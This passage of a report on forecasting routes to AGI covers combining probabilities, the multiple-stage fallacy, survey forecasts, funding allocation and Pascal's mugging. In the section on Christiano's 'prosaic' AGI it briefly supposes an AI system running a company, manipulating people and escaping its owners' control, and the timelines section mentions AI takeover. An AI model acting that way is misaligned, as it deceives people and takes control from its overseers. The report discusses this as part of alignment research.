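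Two routes might both work, but only one can come first, so if 50, 30 and 5 per cent are the chances of each route coming first, they add up to 85 per cent. The chances can also be added if 50 per cent is the chance that scaling is enough and 30 per cent is the chance that AGI needs a new idea which somebody then finds, because those two outcomes can't both happen. Treating either set of numbers as independent would give too low a total.

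### Shared obstacles

Routes to AGI are unlikely to be independent. Both AI and emulation would need huge numbers of advanced chips, so a war over Taiwan could delay both. A financial crash could cut the budgets of language-model companies and their rivals at the same time, and a law against building AGI would probably cover most methods. The routes also draw on the same limited supply of researchers. They may also share a false assumption, for example that a digital computer can do the brain's work affordably.

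Suppose a single shared obstacle has a 20 per cent chance of stopping every route. To keep their overall chances at 50, 30 and 5 per cent, the routes must have chances of 62.5, 37.5 and 6.25 per cent when the obstacle is absent. If they are independent in that case, at least one works about 78 per cent of the time. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance of avoiding the obstacle gives 62.4 per cent, about four points below the figure for fully independent routes. If the obstacle has a 40 per cent chance instead, the total falls to about 55 per cent.

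Competition between routes can instead make the total chance of success higher than independence suggests. While scaling does well, it attracts money and people that other routes could have used. If it fails, they become available, so new ideas would be more likely to succeed in the futures where scaling does not. But investors might decide that AI had been a mistake and put their money into something else.

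Emulation probably depends heavily on progress in AI. Researchers already use neural networks to trace neurons, and the memo's author thinks working out how neurons compute and change will require systems close to AGI. If so, emulation would succeed mostly in futures where AI had already succeeded, and its 5 per cent chance would add almost nothing to the total probability.

Researchers who study AI risks have the same difficulty. In a study from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of risk were each more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends. If those 18 were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warned against combining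 the figures at all, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

### Multiplying too many steps

People can also make a route look hopeless by dividing it into steps and multiplying their chances. For three steps, the correct formula is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The formula is undisputed, but the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to how people use it and called their mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples was the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance of winning would have been less than 2 per cent, but he won the nomination.

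Yudkowsky identified three errors, quoted in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (jefftk, 2016). When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they forget to assume that the earlier stages have succeeded, or they try to but don't adjust their estimate enough. They overlook other ways of reaching the goal. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

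This mistake is easy to make with emulation. Suppose a forecaster thinks it requires five steps: scanning a brain, tracing its neurons, setting their properties, finding the rules of learning and running the result. At 60 per cent each, the total is under 8 per cent. But if the first three succeeded, neuroscience would have turned out to be more tractable than she feared. Assuming at each step that the earlier ones had succeeded, she might give them 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90 per cent, which multiply to about 26 per cent.

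jefftk was replying because Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, a ridiculous case of the fallacy. He answered that he had assumed success at every earlier step, could see no serious alternative path, and had wanted cryonics to work. He also defended the method in general. Businesses routinely predict how many people will become customers by multiplying the share who get through each step, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final share directly.

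The business example is weaker than it looks, because a company can count how many people passed each step last month, and nobody has data like that for emulation. jefftk accepted that it is hard to properly imagine a world where several unlikely things have already happened, and he asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing. Two disputed cases are not enough to show that the method's answers are usually too low.

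Each technical success in emulation makes the next more likely, but it also takes time, during which somebody else may build AGI. Assuming that earlier steps succeed therefore doesn't always raise the chances of later ones. It should raise the estimated chance that emulation will ever work more than the estimated chance that it will come first.

Adding up routes can go wrong in the same way as multiplying steps. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, by a user called TFD, points out that slightly overestimating each of many routes can produce a large total. Suppose ten independent routes each really have a 2 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 18 per cent. Someone who gave each route 5 per cent, which sounds almost as modest, would get 40 per cent. TFD adds that people rarely do this calculation and usually just say that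 there are many ways for something to happen, leaving the reader to imagine a high number.

### Forecasts that don't name a route

Many forecasts address only when AGI will exist, so they avoid these calculations. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI venues, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the survey's latest results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Decoder describes the criteria for Metaculus's main AGI question, and Longterm Wiki keeps a March 2026 copy of the question, which had about 1,800 forecasters at the time.

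| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
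| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Metaculus | A single system with expert knowledge in many fields and robotic skills such as assembling a car, which also passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test | September 2032 |

In an adversarial Turing test, a judge tries hard to expose the machine. By late July, the date on Metaculus's own list of AGI questions had moved only slightly, to October 2032.

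The Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI, 2050, is conditional on most of its panel agreeing that AGI existed before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, which implies about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance by sometime in the late 2050s. However, the experts may be too cautious about the near future. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80 per cent time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's tasks. METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed.

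AI Impacts's two dates contradict each other, as they did in its 2023 survey. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date when machines can do every occupation should be no later than the date when they can do every task. It is 56 years later, and the researchers say they don't know why the difference is so large. Since the 2023 survey, the date for tasks has moved 5 years earlier and the date for occupations 18 years earlier. AI Impacts published this round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. It analysed 1,580 responses after inviting nearly 20,000 people, and probably heard from too few researchers at the leading companies.

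None of these definitions specifies a route, but some would make it hard for an emulation to qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit allows about $1,000 an hour for work that a person does for $200, so an emulation costing $40,000 an hour would not count until it was 40 times cheaper. Metaculus requires a single system, which would seem to exclude a collection of emulated specialists. AI Impacts requires physical work as well as thought. An emulation could therefore be the first AGI by this report's definition and meet none of the other three definitions.

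Other forecasts do depend on a route. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures project, uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute would produce an automated programmer. Such a forecast is of little use for estimating the chances of emulation or of a completely new design. Scott Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* depends partly on a route. He gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, mainly because of current trends, but leaves a 25 per cent chance of a date after 2045. He leaves that chance partly because of what he calls "a residual uncertainty" that he is wrong about everything.

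A forecaster can also expect AGI early without expecting scaling to be enough. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 66 per cent thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 52.4 per cent said it would take a fundamental discovery. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of respondents must have held both views. Perhaps many of them, like Alexander in his argument about waiting times, expect the discovery to come soon. Only 19.4 per cent of respondents were confident that current methods were enough. The sample is small, but the answers are more recent than AI Impacts's.

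A forecast of AGI by any route can show how much a forecaster is relying on routes she hasn't listed. Suppose she accepts an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and gives her listed routes a combined 66.75 per cent by the same date, using the same definition. The remaining 13.25 points must come from futures in which only an unlisted route works. If her listed routes overlap completely, their combined chance is only 50 per cent and the remainder is 30 points. If they don't overlap at all, their chances add up to 85 per cent, which is more than her total, so she has to change at least one estimate.

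Leaving some probability for unlisted routes is reasonable. The ways of building AI that Bostrom described in The Conversation in 2014 did not include training a network to predict text. His list still covered language models because its category of artificial intelligence was broad, but a forecaster with a narrower list would have missed the method that most people now expect to reach AGI first.

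## How expected value weighs an unlikely route

Suppose a forecaster gives scaling a 60 per cent chance of producing the first AGI, new ideas 25 per cent and emulation 2 per cent, and leaves 13 per cent for no AGI at all. Whether she can ignore emulation depends on what she is deciding. If she wants to know whether AI will be good or bad overall, perhaps before voting on a law to stop it, she needs to consider how good or bad each outcome would be. If she is deciding which route's problems to spend money on, she also needs to consider how much her money would change the outcome.

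### What AI as a whole is worth

The expected value of AI is a sum over the three routes:

p<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub>v<sub>3</sub>

Here p is the chance that a route comes first, and v is the value of the outcome if it does, compared with a world that never builds AGI. If each of the three outcomes is worth 10 units, the total is 8.7, of which emulation contributes 0.2. Doubling the value of an emulation-first world raises the total only to 8.9. That world would have to be worth 300 units to contribute as much as scaling.

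An unlikely route matters more when the likely ones nearly cancel. Suppose the forecaster values a world where scaling comes first at 1, one where new ideas come first at −2, and one where emulation comes first at −10. The expected value is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.1. Without emulation, it would be +0.1, so a route with a 2 per cent chance determines whether AI looks good or bad. But raising the value of scaling from 1 to 1.2 makes the total positive again, and nobody can estimate the value of a whole future that finely, so she doesn't know whether the total is positive.

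### Where the next unit of effort should go

A donor can't change most of what goes into that sum. What she needs to compare is how much good a little more effort would do on each route:

expected gain = probability × stakes × leverage

The stakes are the difference between a good outcome and a bad one if that route comes first. Leverage is how much a unit of effort would improve the outcome in that case, as a share of the stakes. If emulation would go well whatever anyone did, its stakes would be zero, even if the outcome were very valuable.

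Suppose the stakes are equal, and that spending another million dollars on the problems of scaling would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.01 percentage points if scaling comes first. With a 60 per cent chance that scaling comes first, the expected gain is 0.006 points. Emulation has only a 2 per cent chance of coming first, so to match that gain, a million dollars spent on it would have to raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.3 points if it does, thirty times as much as for scaling.

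That is a lot, but it isn't absurd, because fewer than 500 people work on emulation and the first few researchers in a field can pick the easiest problems. But a field can also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, and then an extra million achieves very little.

### Dividing a budget

If leverage stayed the same at every level of spending, the whole budget should go to the route with the highest product. In practice, returns diminish, and the best split depends on how fast they diminish.

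Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of spending on a route brings the same improvement. The next dollar on a route that already gets x dollars has leverage proportional to 1/x. At the best split, moving a dollar from one route to another gains nothing, so probability × stakes / x must be equal for every route. Each route's share of the budget is therefore proportional to its probability times its stakes. If there are only two routes, with equal stakes and probabilities of 60 and 2 per cent, the less likely one, emulation, gets 2/62 of the budget, or about 3 per cent. If its stakes were five times as high, it would get 10/70, or about 14 per cent.

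The table shows how much this result owes to the logarithm.

| How returns diminish | Share for the 60% route | Share for the 2% route |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 0% |
| Four times the money doubles the result | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Each doubling of the money adds the same amount | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| Each doubling of the money halves the remaining problem | 84.6% | 15.4% |

Nobody has measured which row describes research on emulation, or on AI generally. With a logarithm, spending nothing on a route also counts as infinitely bad, so every route gets a share. But real projects have a minimum size, and 3 per cent of a small charity's budget might not pay for one researcher.

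The shares apply to everyone's combined spending, so a donor should also account for what others already spend. Suppose she has $100 million and thinks emulation has a 2 per cent chance. If others already spend $510 million on scaling's problems and $10 million on emulation's, the combined $620 million should include $20 million for emulation, so she should give it $10 million, or a tenth of her budget. If others already spend $500 million on scaling's problems and $20 million on emulation's, she should give emulation nothing, even though her estimate of its chance is the same.

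### Christiano's case for "prosaic" AGI

In 2016, many people thought known methods were unlikely to produce AGI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that November that the possibility deserved study anyway. He called it prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. The scaling hypothesis predicts something close to this. Christiano wanted prosaic AGI to be the largest focus of research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want.

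He gave it a "reasonable chance", which he put at more than 10 per cent, so his best estimate may have been much higher. He also guessed that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have given the same group of methods a 10 to 20 per cent chance.

Christiano thought the stakes were high because researchers could train a system to maximise an easily measured goal, such as profit, but didn't know how to train one to serve its owners' real interests. A company run by such a system might outcompete human firms, partly by manipulating people, and its shareholders would benefit only while they kept control of it. When a reader later asked whether well-chosen rewards could produce a mind that carried out human wishes, Christiano replied that he didn't think anyone knew how to choose them.

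He also argued that researchers could begin alignment work at once, because they could already write code that might become prosaic AGI with enough computing power. Whatever AGI people eventually built would probably use many of the same techniques, so the work would be useful even if the first AGI also needed a new idea. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within fifteen years as if it came later. If each period is weighted by its probability times the importance of the work, someone who gave the early dates only a 20 per cent chance would put 2/(2 + 0.8), or about 71 per cent, of the total weight on them, and prosaic AGI was most likely at those dates.

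He also answered the worry that researchers might bet on the wrong design. Suppose work on one design is useless for every other. Researchers who wait until they know the right design can make all their work count, whereas those who bet now on the most likely design, which has probability p of being right, can expect a share p of their work to count. Knowing the right design therefore makes them at most 1/p times as productive. That is a factor of two if p is 50 per cent, and only ten even if p is 10 per cent. They must weigh this gain against the years they would lose by waiting.

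Some researchers thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, in which case work on it would have no leverage. Christiano thought nobody had good enough evidence to be confident of that. He added that if it was true, people urgently needed to know, because they would then have to agree not to build such systems to prevent a catastrophe.

Prosaic AGI has since become the leading candidate, but his argument would have been just as good if it hadn't. The same argument supports work on emulation less strongly. Nobody can yet write down the program, and much of what researchers would learn about keeping an emulated person sane would be useless for a language model. Emulation is also likely to arrive late.

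### The same reasoning applied to dates

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive make the same calculation for dates instead of routes. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares how much good people could do if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

One way to help is to reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The gain is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. That value may also depend on the date. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the note, each estimated it by multiplying four probabilities. The table gives Taylor's probabilities and their product, along with MacAskill's product.

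| Given no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group gains nearly all the power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have influence | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They avoid serious mistakes in reflecting and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Taylor's product | 21% | 27% | 16% |
| MacAskill's product | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

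The note prints 14 per cent for Taylor's 2045 product, but her four numbers multiply to 16 per cent. Taylor and MacAskill differ roughly fourfold on the chance of an excellent future, mainly because MacAskill is far more pessimistic about people's values, but they agree quite closely on how the dates compare. Saving the future is worth 29 per cent more in 2035 than in 2027 on her figures and 54 per cent more on his. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 world only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

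She must then account for how likely each world is. If she thinks the 2035 world is three times as likely as the 2027 world, she would need to cut the risk in the 2027 world by roughly 4 to 4.6 points.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet the first condition. Donors have more reason to aim for around 2035, because money is hard to spend well quickly and can grow if they wait. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and ten more years at that rate would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9.3. For work on making the future better if no takeover happens, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour dates around 2045, since the world is more likely to survive a transition that takes that long. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another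 day, could have ranked the short dates first.

The philosopher Toby Ord is also wary of concentrating on short timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that experts disagree so much that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, gives a 24 per cent chance that AI matching top human experts will arrive only after the next two American presidential terms.

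Ord gives the example of a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving before then at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the expected value it would otherwise have had. He accepts that direct work on AI safety is also worth more now, while few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Still, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

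He thinks governments hedge too little against early AI, while people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on it. Some of his readers disagreed. One complained that research on problems other than alignment rarely explains how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Another argued that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early.

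On the blog Multiplier, tlevin uses numbers to argue for short timelines. He starts with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of "decision importance", the share of important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. Greenblatt dates these decisions later than the technology itself, because many of them will follow it. tlevin then multiplies each share by leverage, which he sets three times higher before 2029 and three times lower after 2036.

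| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

He applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make her 40 per cent more effective each year until the end of 2036. Without the leverage adjustment, studying first scores 1.4 × 45 = 63 points, slightly more than the 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for going straight to work. With the adjustment, going straight to work scores 87 and studying first scores about 60.

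The multiplier of three comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says it may be totally wrong. But going straight to work still wins as long as leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times its later level. The choice is more sensitive to the 40 per cent benefit of the degree. If the degree doubled her effectiveness, the scores would be 87 and 86.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists arguments for planning around early AI and for planning around late AI, and two of them show that worry about catastrophe can support either. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the dangerous futures to be ones where AI arrives unusually early, and should prepare for those. But someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost certain may see hope only in futures where AI arrives late. Delaney leans towards planning for a date that leaves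 a 30 per cent chance of AI arriving sooner.

These adjustments also change the weight of each route. Human emulation in the late 2040s falls entirely in tlevin's last period, whose share of the total falls from 40 per cent to 13. On his numbers, a donor should discount emulation for being late as well as unlikely. Emulation would regain some weight if scaling failed, which Koene of Carboncopies wants to hedge against.

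### What $100 million of emulation research might buy

Some people would fund emulation because they think it could make AI safer. In the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser calls the idea "huge if true". People could copy alignment researchers and run the copies faster, in addition to slowing AI down or helping the researchers work more productively. A copy of a human might also be easier to trust than a language model.

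The author of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts this. Scanning would kill the person, at least temporarily, and drugs or small genetic differences can change a personality so much that a slightly wrong emulation might behave as if drunk or insane. Ordinary AI would also be cheaper and better tested. The memo's author sees a serious use for emulations only if the world agrees to a moratorium on more advanced AI and emulations become ready before the moratorium collapses. Their estimate of what $100 million would achieve in that case runs as follows:

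1. There is a 10 per cent chance that emulations of trusted people would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that the world would agree to a moratorium. Together these make 1 per cent.
2. The money brings emulation forward by 0.3 months. AI would redo most of the earlier research anyway, so little of it would save time.
3. Those 0.3 months have a 0.3 per cent chance of making the difference between finishing in time and finishing too late.
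4. Finishing in time lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 1,000 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this is 10 percentage points.

Multiplying gives 0.01 × 0.003 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points, or a 3 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

The third step uses a small model. Suppose an emulation takes T months to build during the moratorium, which has the same chance h of collapsing each month. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the collapse would have come in the last Δ months, and the chance of that is about:

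h × Δ × e<sup>−hT</sup>

If the moratorium is very stable, the emulation will be ready in time anyway, and if it is very fragile, the moratorium will collapse long before the emulation is ready. The chance is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, that is 0.9 per cent. The paper reduces this to 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be so convenient.

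The estimate is a product, so a tenfold error in any probability changes the result tenfold. Some inputs can increase more than others.

| Input | Memo's figure | Highest possible | Largest increase in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations are useful in principle | 10% | 100% | 10 times |
| The world agrees to a moratorium | 10% | 100% | 10 times |
| Risk at stake | 1,000 basis points | 10,000 basis points | 10 times |
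| How well the moratorium's length suits the 0.3 months | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3 times |
| Time saved | 0.3 months | 12 months | About 70 times |

The time saved can therefore change the result most. It depends on how much of today's research an AI would have to repeat, which the author can only roughly guess. If $100 million saved three months instead of 0.3, the result would be about eleven times higher. Someone arguing for a much lower result could most easily dispute the 10 per cent for usefulness, since the author spends most of the memo arguing that emulations would have no important use.

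Each additional dollar also reduces risk by less as the grant grows. By the memo's estimates, $10 million would save 0.15 months, $100 million 0.3 months and $1 billion 0.5 months. The first $10 million therefore reduces risk at a rate of 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, the next $90 million at about 0.17, and the $900 million after that at about 0.02. Someone could reasonably support a small grant for emulation and oppose a large one without changing their mind about the route.

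### The costs of preparing too much or too little

A common argument for preparing for unlikely kinds of AGI is that being unprepared would cost far more than preparing for nothing. Sarma and colleagues discuss it for early dates, but it applies equally to unlikely routes. In its simplest form, preparation costs C and prevents a share e of a loss L that happens with probability p. Preparing is worthwhile if:

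p × e × L > C

If preparation costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a $50 billion loss, it is worthwhile for any probability above 4 per cent.

Sarma and colleagues also present the case against relying too heavily on expected-value reasoning. Money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Rules written too early may favour large companies that can afford to comply, weaken open-source developers, or discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. People tend to underestimate these harms because they are spread out and delayed. Taken to extremes, expected-value reasoning could justify almost any precaution, because anyone can name a large enough catastrophe.

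They respond by favouring measures that are useful whichever future arrives, such as having government experts who can evaluate AI systems and track their capabilities. These futures include one in which AGI comes from a fundamentally different paradigm. In the example above, a measure that helped only with emulation would fail the 4 per cent test, because emulation has a 2 per cent chance. It would easily pass if it worked for all three routes, which together have an 87 per cent chance.

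This is good advice for governments, but it helps a donor less in choosing between specialised projects. It also requires some judgement about probability. For security, Sarma and colleagues advise planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, so someone has to decide which are plausible. On jobs, they think governments can mostly wait for visible effects before acting, but should build retraining and unemployment support systems in advance because they take years to set up.

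### Cheap tests of a route

Even when a route does not justify a large programme, it may be worth paying to find out whether it works. Suppose a route has a 2 per cent chance of being viable, and a $100 million programme would bring benefits worth $3 billion if it is. The programme's expected benefit is $60 million, which is less than it costs, so a donor should not fund it.

Suppose a test gives a positive result for 90 per cent of viable routes and 10 per cent of unviable ones. The chance of a positive result is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.6 per cent, and a positive result raises the chance that the route is viable to 15.5 per cent. That raises the programme's expected benefit to about $466 million, so she should fund it. If she runs the test and funds the programme only after a positive result, her expected gain before paying for the test is 0.116 × ($466 million − $100 million), or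 about $42 million. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $42 million for the test, even though she would reject the programme today.

A test has this kind of value only if some result would change her decision. If 60 per cent of hopeless routes also passed, a positive result would raise the chance only to about 3 per cent. She would still refuse the programme, so the test would be worth nothing to her.

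Researchers could run a fairly cheap test of one of emulation's hardest problems, learning how neurons change with experience. Nobody has tried to learn the full set of rules for even one type of neuron. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, ten thousand measurements would cost about $5 million. If that were enough for one type, and each of the brain's 100 to 1,000 types needed as many, the whole task would take one to ten million measurements and cost roughly $100 million to $1 billion. If ten thousand measurements revealed no stable rule, the total could be far higher, but a donor could drop the route after spending only $5 million.

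Tests are less useful when their results come too late. Ord expects the uncertainty about AI's arrival to last until it is almost here, when only blunt responses will be left. The fastest emulation plans would also take years to test in small animals, and anyone who waited for the results would lose those years.

### When funding a route does harm

This reasoning assumes that effort on a route improves the outcome. Effort can also make that route succeed sooner or advance a different route, and then the leverage may be negative.

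If funding only changes which route comes first, its value is:

change in probability × (value of that route's outcome − value of the outcome it displaces)

Raising emulation's chance from 2 to 2.1 per cent and lowering scaling's to match could do good or harm, depending on whether an emulation-first world would be better or worse than a scaling-first one. But working on a route's dangers can help without making the route more likely. A donor who worries about emulation might fund research on how to protect or control emulated people, but not faster microscopes.

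Emulation research could also advance ordinary AI, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues. But one commenter made an exception for mapping brain wiring, which suggests that a donor should judge each project separately.

The emulation memo treats as negligible the one day by which $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward. But the benefit is so small that the research does more harm than good if AGI arriving a day earlier raises the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.03 basis points, or about 0.11 percentage points per year. Many people who worry about AI think an extra year to prepare would reduce the risk by much more than that, and they should conclude from the memo's own figures that the $100 million grant is harmful. A $10 million grant does better, since it keeps half the benefit and, if the effect on AGI is proportional to spending, causes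 only a tenth of the acceleration. It breaks even if a year's delay reduces the risk by about 0.55 percentage points.

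## Objections when the probability is very small

Estimates like the 3 in a million chance that $100 million of emulation research would prevent a catastrophe make people distrust expected-value reasoning. If the stakes are high enough, the rule of maximizing expected value can favor a chance that small, or even one a billion times smaller, over a guaranteed benefit. Some critics think this shows a fault in the rule itself. Others accept the rule but doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities and stakes well enough to use it.

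### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal values the 10 livres in the wallet as much as one happy day of life. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance (10<sup>−16</sup>) that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10<sup>18</sup> × 10<sup>−16</sup> = 100 days, and the wallet is worth only one day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

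More scepticism would not have saved him. If paying costs c and the promised value V arrives with probability p, expected value favours paying whenever:

pV > c

However small p is, the mugger can promise more than c/p, as long as p is above zero and Pascal puts no limit on the value of extra happy days.

One reply is that the probability p should fall as the value V rises. Earlier in the story, Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times the money. Baumann (2009) builds on this remark in *Counting on numbers*. If a promise ten times larger is at least ten times less believable, the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating.

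Yudkowsky (2007) had already explained why probabilities might not fall fast enough to offset the growing stakes in *Pascal's Mugging*, the post that named the problem. His mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people otherwise. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. Under Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. But huge numbers can have short descriptions. For example, changing a promise from 10<sup>9</sup> days to 10<sup>99</sup> adds one digit. If that digit takes eight bits, the promise becomes 256 times less probable but 10<sup>90</sup> times larger.

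Yudkowsky was thinking about how to design an AI. A person would laugh at the mugger, but an AI that followed such a formula might let tiny differences between tiny probabilities determine everything it did. He had no solution, but said he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than pay the mugger.

Some of his readers thought the mugger might just as easily kill the people because he had received the money, so the two possibilities should cancel. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the slightest imbalance is enough to favor paying. The economist Robin Hanson, as described in Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, argued that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the prior chance of being one of them should be at most about 1/N. Multiplying N lives by that chance gives an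 expected stake of at most about one life. Yudkowsky later objected that someone who reasoned like this could hardly ever believe she was in such a position, even if the mugger performed miracles in front of her.

### A chain of good trades

People can dismiss a mugger because he is probably lying, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents a similar problem in which nobody lies. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil, who keeps his promises, offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten times as many years, with a slightly lower chance of working. He then offers her another swap on the same terms.

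In their version each trade reduces the remaining probability by 0.1 per cent, and after 50,000 trades it is less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. It falls faster if each trade reduces it by 1 per cent. After n trades the ticket is then worth 10<sup>n</sup> years and works with probability 0.99<sup>n</sup>. That probability reaches 1 per cent when n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.99, or about 458.2, so the 459th trade takes it just below 1 per cent.

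| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 98.01% |
| 69 | 10<sup>69</sup> | 50% |
| 459 | 10<sup>459</sup> | 0.99% |
| 2,062 | 10<sup>2062</sup> | 1 in a billion |

Each trade offers ten times as many years of life for a 1 per cent loss of probability. This multiplies the expected number of years by 9.9, and refusing it seems overcautious. But a woman who accepts 2,062 trades has swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. She can take every trade, refuse one of them, or deny that a series of improvements must add up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects implies one of these three responses.

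**Taking every trade** leads to fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Beckstead and Thomas call almost the same view recklessness. Besides recommending absurd gambles, fanaticism conflicts with some very plausible principles. The St Petersburg game, for example, pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Whatever the player wins, she should want to exchange it for another turn, so the game is better than each of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any fanatical theory must accept a similar conclusion, unless it rejects the even more obvious principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

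Fanaticism is harder to defend when the prize could be infinite. A fanatic who prefers some tiny chance of an enormous finite good to any sure thing should also prefer the same chance of an infinite good. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, points out that nobody can be certain that infinite value is out of reach, so fanatics should constantly look for ways to make it even slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but instead spend nearly everything on a search for infinite value that is almost sure to fail. Beckstead and Thomas think the practical difference may be small for now, because helping civilisation survive would be a good plan on either view.

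**Refusing a trade.** Beckstead and Thomas call such a refusal timidity, and the most natural reason for it is that value has an upper limit. Suppose y years are worth y/(y + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The woman accepts five trades and holds a ticket for 100,000 years, worth 0.9901 if it works. She refuses a sixth trade, however many years the devil offers, because it would multiply her chance by 0.99 and no number of years is worth more than 1.

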